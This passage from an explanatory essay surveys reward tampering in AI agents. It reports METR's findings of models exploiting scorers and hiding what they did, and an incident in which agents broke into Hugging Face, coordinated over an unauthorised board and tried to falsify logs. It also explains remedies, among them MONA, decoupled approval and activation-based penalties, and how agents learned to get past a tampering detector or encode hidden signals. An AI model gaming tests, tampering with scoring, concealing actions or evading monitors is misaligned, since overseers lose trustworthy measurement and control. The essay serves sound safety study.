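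The reported figures suggest that the rewards themselves explain both faults more simply. In Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps almost perfectly and earned an observed reward of 24.07, hardly more than the 22 from stepping back and forth. In Absent Supervisor, the short cut earns more when the supervisor is absent. Even an agent that had explored every route would have little reason to run laps and good reason to take the short cut when unsupervised, so better exploration could not be expected to cure either fault.

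### Cheating on METR's tests

METR, a nonprofit research group, measures how well AI systems do long software tasks. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), models from several developers tried to get impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or changing the task's setup. Some changed the tests or scoring code, which is tampering. Others found an answer that the scorer used to check their work.

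These models seemed to know that their behaviour was not what users wanted, and they rejected cheating strategies when METR asked about them. Instructions did not reliably prevent cheating. A table in MIRI's review gives a reward-hacking rate of 80% with the original prompt and 95% with a request to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. The increase could be due to chance if the number of runs was small.

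The behaviour has since become common enough to interfere with measuring what models can do. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same standard software for running agents. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks and normally counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

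Neither figure is a good measure of the model's honest ability. It may have cheated on tasks it could have solved, which would make 11.3 hours too low, and on tasks it could not have solved, which would make 270 hours too high. The cheating rate also includes only detected cheating, so a model that hid it better would look more honest. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model tried to conceal what it had done after extracting hidden solutions. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.

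METR was evaluating these models, not training them, so a high score brought them no reward. The models may have cheated out of habit from training, or because they had learned to care about scoring well. They may also have believed they were still in training and cheated for reward. The cheating alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, learned during a total of six days at OpenAI.

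*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that ran in separate, closed-off environments but communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs.

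The Decoder had earlier described the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions to the test, which is cheating but not tampering. Greenblatt says the agents tried to deceive the scorer. That would be attempted tampering, because the scorer is part of the channel that carries the result. But it would be only weak evidence that the agents wanted reward, because an agent whose goal is to pass the test has just as much reason to deceive the scorer.

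Investigators could learn more by running the same agents on a similar test, in secure conditions, after convincing them that nobody would record a score. An agent that cared only about the score should then lose interest in the scorer. METR evidently regards motive as an open question. Soon after OpenAI disclosed the incident, The Decoder reported that METR wanted companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious cases of misbehaviour and how training had produced them. METR also wanted independent researchers to lead or at least review these investigations.

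The investigators had only six days to study 1,200 agents, and they depended on OpenAI for access. METR states that, apart from removals noted in its report, OpenAI removed no information that was important to the conclusions.

### Putting the reward process out of reach

The most direct remedy is to prevent the agent from changing the process that computes its reward. Wu and Tang's experiment gives a good estimate of how much this helps, because they also trained models that could not touch the tests. They then gave every model access to the tests on new problems to see whether it would rewrite them, and measured its coding ability separately with the tests protected. These are the results for Phi:

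| How Wu and Tang trained Phi | Tampers when it has access | Solves the problem when it has none |
|---|---|---|
| With access, no penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| With access, penalty from another model acting as judge | 31.6% | 8.1% |
| With access, penalty for internal signs of taking a short cut | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| Without access | 2.5% | 15.2% |

Restricting access to the tests during training led to less tampering and better code than either penalty did. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access is generally simpler than their method, which they developed partly to study how tampering works.

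The last row is also relevant to the dispute over whether trained agents seek reward. Training had rewarded this model for passing tests but never for rewriting them, and it almost never rewrote them when it got the chance. This result supports Turner's view that an agent tampers only if training has reinforced tampering, but only weakly, because such a small model may not have understood what its access allowed it to do.

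Kumar and colleagues compare this remedy to computer security. A robotics laboratory can keep a robot physically away from the computer that calculates its reward. Developers can also train an agent only on data they collected earlier, so that nothing it does affects its feedback. But most developers will want to collect new data once the agent is in use, which again gives the agent an opportunity to interfere.

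It is harder to isolate an agent from its reward when its work involves the things that determine the reward. An assistant rewarded for a person's satisfaction can influence that satisfaction by talking to them. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs most of a trading firm and quietly changes how the firm calculates its profit. The owners could check by regularly selling everything for cash, but that would be expensive. Designers also can't assume that a barrier works. In the Hugging Face incident, agents communicated despite being in separate environments.

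### Short horizons with an overseer's foresight

When an agent can reach its reward channel, a designer can instead remove the benefit of preparing to tamper. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training the agent to consider only the reward for its next action. An overseer supplies the foresight by adding approval for actions that seem likely to be useful later. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent maximises

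immediate reward + the overseer's approval,

instead of the sum of all its future rewards.

In the ten-step example, the first step of the break-in earns 0 and a step of work earns 1. The 80 points that the break-in would earn later no longer count, so an agent trained this way chooses work unless the overseer rates the break-in more than 1 point higher than work.

Farquhar and colleagues compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In each, they used the same feedback for both methods.

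In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for valid, correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass. The MONA model earned less reward in training, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In the second, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided the loan from the rewritten text. In the synthetic data, cash flow matched the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality matched it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but questioned the same figures when the applicant was English. The MONA model did about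 as well as it could without using nationality.

The third is a clear case of tampering. An agent in a gridworld earns 1 for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera ends the game when it detects the first block going in, but the agent can use one block to hide the hole from the camera and then push in both. The second block adds 1 to the reward, so blocking the camera pays off if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents with a long horizon learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not.

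MONA doesn't stop tampering that increases reward in a single step, so the ten-step agent would still tamper if someone had left its memory open. In the programming task, a model could write code that returns the expected answer for each test. An agent also still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action. If it has acquired a goal elsewhere in training, it may pursue long-term tampering that MONA did not encourage.

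The approval must also come from judging the plan without seeing how it turns out. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the results of a second, unchanging model's decisions, the first model again learned to pass nationality to the second in a hidden code.

However, a MONA agent can't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no human overseer would have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't recommend the method for present systems, but intend it for future ones whose plans people can't evaluate well enough.

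### Approval separate from the action

An older remedy changes which action the feedback applies to. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tested it in REALab, where an agent moves around a simulated room and collects apples. The distance between two blocks in the room stores the agent's feedback, so the agent can change that feedback by picking up or pushing the blocks.

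Ordinarily, an agent receives feedback on the action it takes. With decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy, carries out one, and asks the supervisor about the other. Training uses the answer only to adjust how often the agent chooses the action it asked about.

Suppose the agent works half the time and tampers half the time. The supervisor scores work 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. Under the ordinary method, the agent receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so training encourages tampering. Under the decoupled method, the agent tampers half the time whichever action it asks about, so tampering raises the average score for both actions by 5. The agent receives an average of 6 when it asks about work and 5 when it asks about tampering. Training therefore favours work by 1 point, as it would without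 any tampering.

Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback was off by more than 10 at any point. These are some of their results:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval for each action, not decoupled | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on reward it could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

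The last agent had no reason to move the blocks, so its 6% was presumably accidental, and decoupled approval did no worse. Most of the improvement came from judging one action at a time, as MONA also does. Without decoupling, an agent judged this way gathered apples normally but tampered when its route brought it close to a block.

The method depends on any tampering changing every answer by the same amount. If the agent could persuade the supervisor to add 10 only when asked about tampering, the average answer would be 5 for tampering and only 1 for work, so training would favour tampering. The supervisor must also judge the long-term effects of each action correctly. In the experiment, the supervisor was a program trained on the true rewards, which a designer would not have for a real problem.

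### Trained aversion compared with guilt and shame

Developers can also penalise tampering during training, hoping the model will learn to avoid it. How closely this resembles guilt or shame depends partly on what triggers the penalty.

Uesato and colleagues tried a penalty that, like shame, depends on the risk of discovery. They trained a detector on examples of tampering and used it to reduce the agent's reward and end the episode when it gave a fairly high probability of tampering. The detector caught every episode of tampering by another agent that had not trained against it. The agent that trained against it eventually learned to nudge the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. This agent tampered in 84% of episodes, slightly more than an ordinary agent, and in 46% of all episodes it tampered without the detector ending the episode.

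The loan experiment may not be a second example of a monitor teaching concealment. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the model gained reward for mentioning nationality. It still conveyed nationality covertly, through the tone of its summaries. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training, so the penalty probably didn't teach it to conceal.

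Wu and Tang's best penalty is closer to guilt, because it depends on the model's internal activity instead of visible behaviour. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the speaker was taking an illegitimate short cut, and used 60 of them to find the corresponding pattern in the model's activity. They then scored each attempt at a problem by how strongly it showed this pattern. If the score was z standard deviations above the average for the group, they multiplied the reward by

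1 − α / (1 + e^(−z)),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Attempts at or below the average kept their full reward.

This penalty has the same threshold as guilt did in the calculations for the ten-step agent. A successful rewrite earns 3.5, and a failed honest attempt that compiles earns 0.5, so the penalty must exceed 3 to make tampering the worse choice. For an attempt with z = 1, the penalty is about 2.6 when α is 1 and about 5.1 when α is 2. When Wu and Tang raised α from 1 to 2, Phi's rate of tampering fell from 84.0% to 24.9%.

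The sentences had nothing to do with programming, yet the pattern was stronger in a tampering attempt than in an honest one about 97% of the time. A model's representation of "taking a shortcut" can therefore carry over to a new subject. But Wu and Tang measured tampering only with the same test function they used in training, so their results don't show whether the trained aversion would extend to other kinds of tampering, such as altering a log.

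METR's findings give reason for doubt, because the models it tested rejected cheating in conversation and then cheated. Recognising that an act is wrong and refusing to do it are separate abilities, in models as in people. To test whether an aversion generalises, researchers could train a model to avoid one kind of tampering and then offer it another, both when it believes someone is watching and when it believes nobody is. Refusing in both cases would resemble guilt, while refusing only when it believes it is being watched would resemble shame.

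Some researchers are trying almost the opposite approach. Wu and Tang mention inoculation prompting, which draws out an unwanted trait during training so that the model shows it less afterwards. Nothing in human guilt or shame closely resembles this.

A trained penalty also differs from an emotion because it need not involve any feeling. It is a number used to adjust the model's parameters during training. When the model later faces a choice, it need not lose points, feel distress or foresee anything unpleasant. The conditions for deterrence apply to the training process, which has to detect tampering and score it lower than honest work. A model also can't numb the penalty as a drinker numbs shame, because the penalty has already changed the model's parameters. If the penalty succeeded, its effect is more like a value or a habit than a passing emotion.

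A person who gets away with theft may still feel guilty and return the money. But if a detector misses a model's tampering, the model receives the full reward, and training makes it more likely to tamper the same way again.
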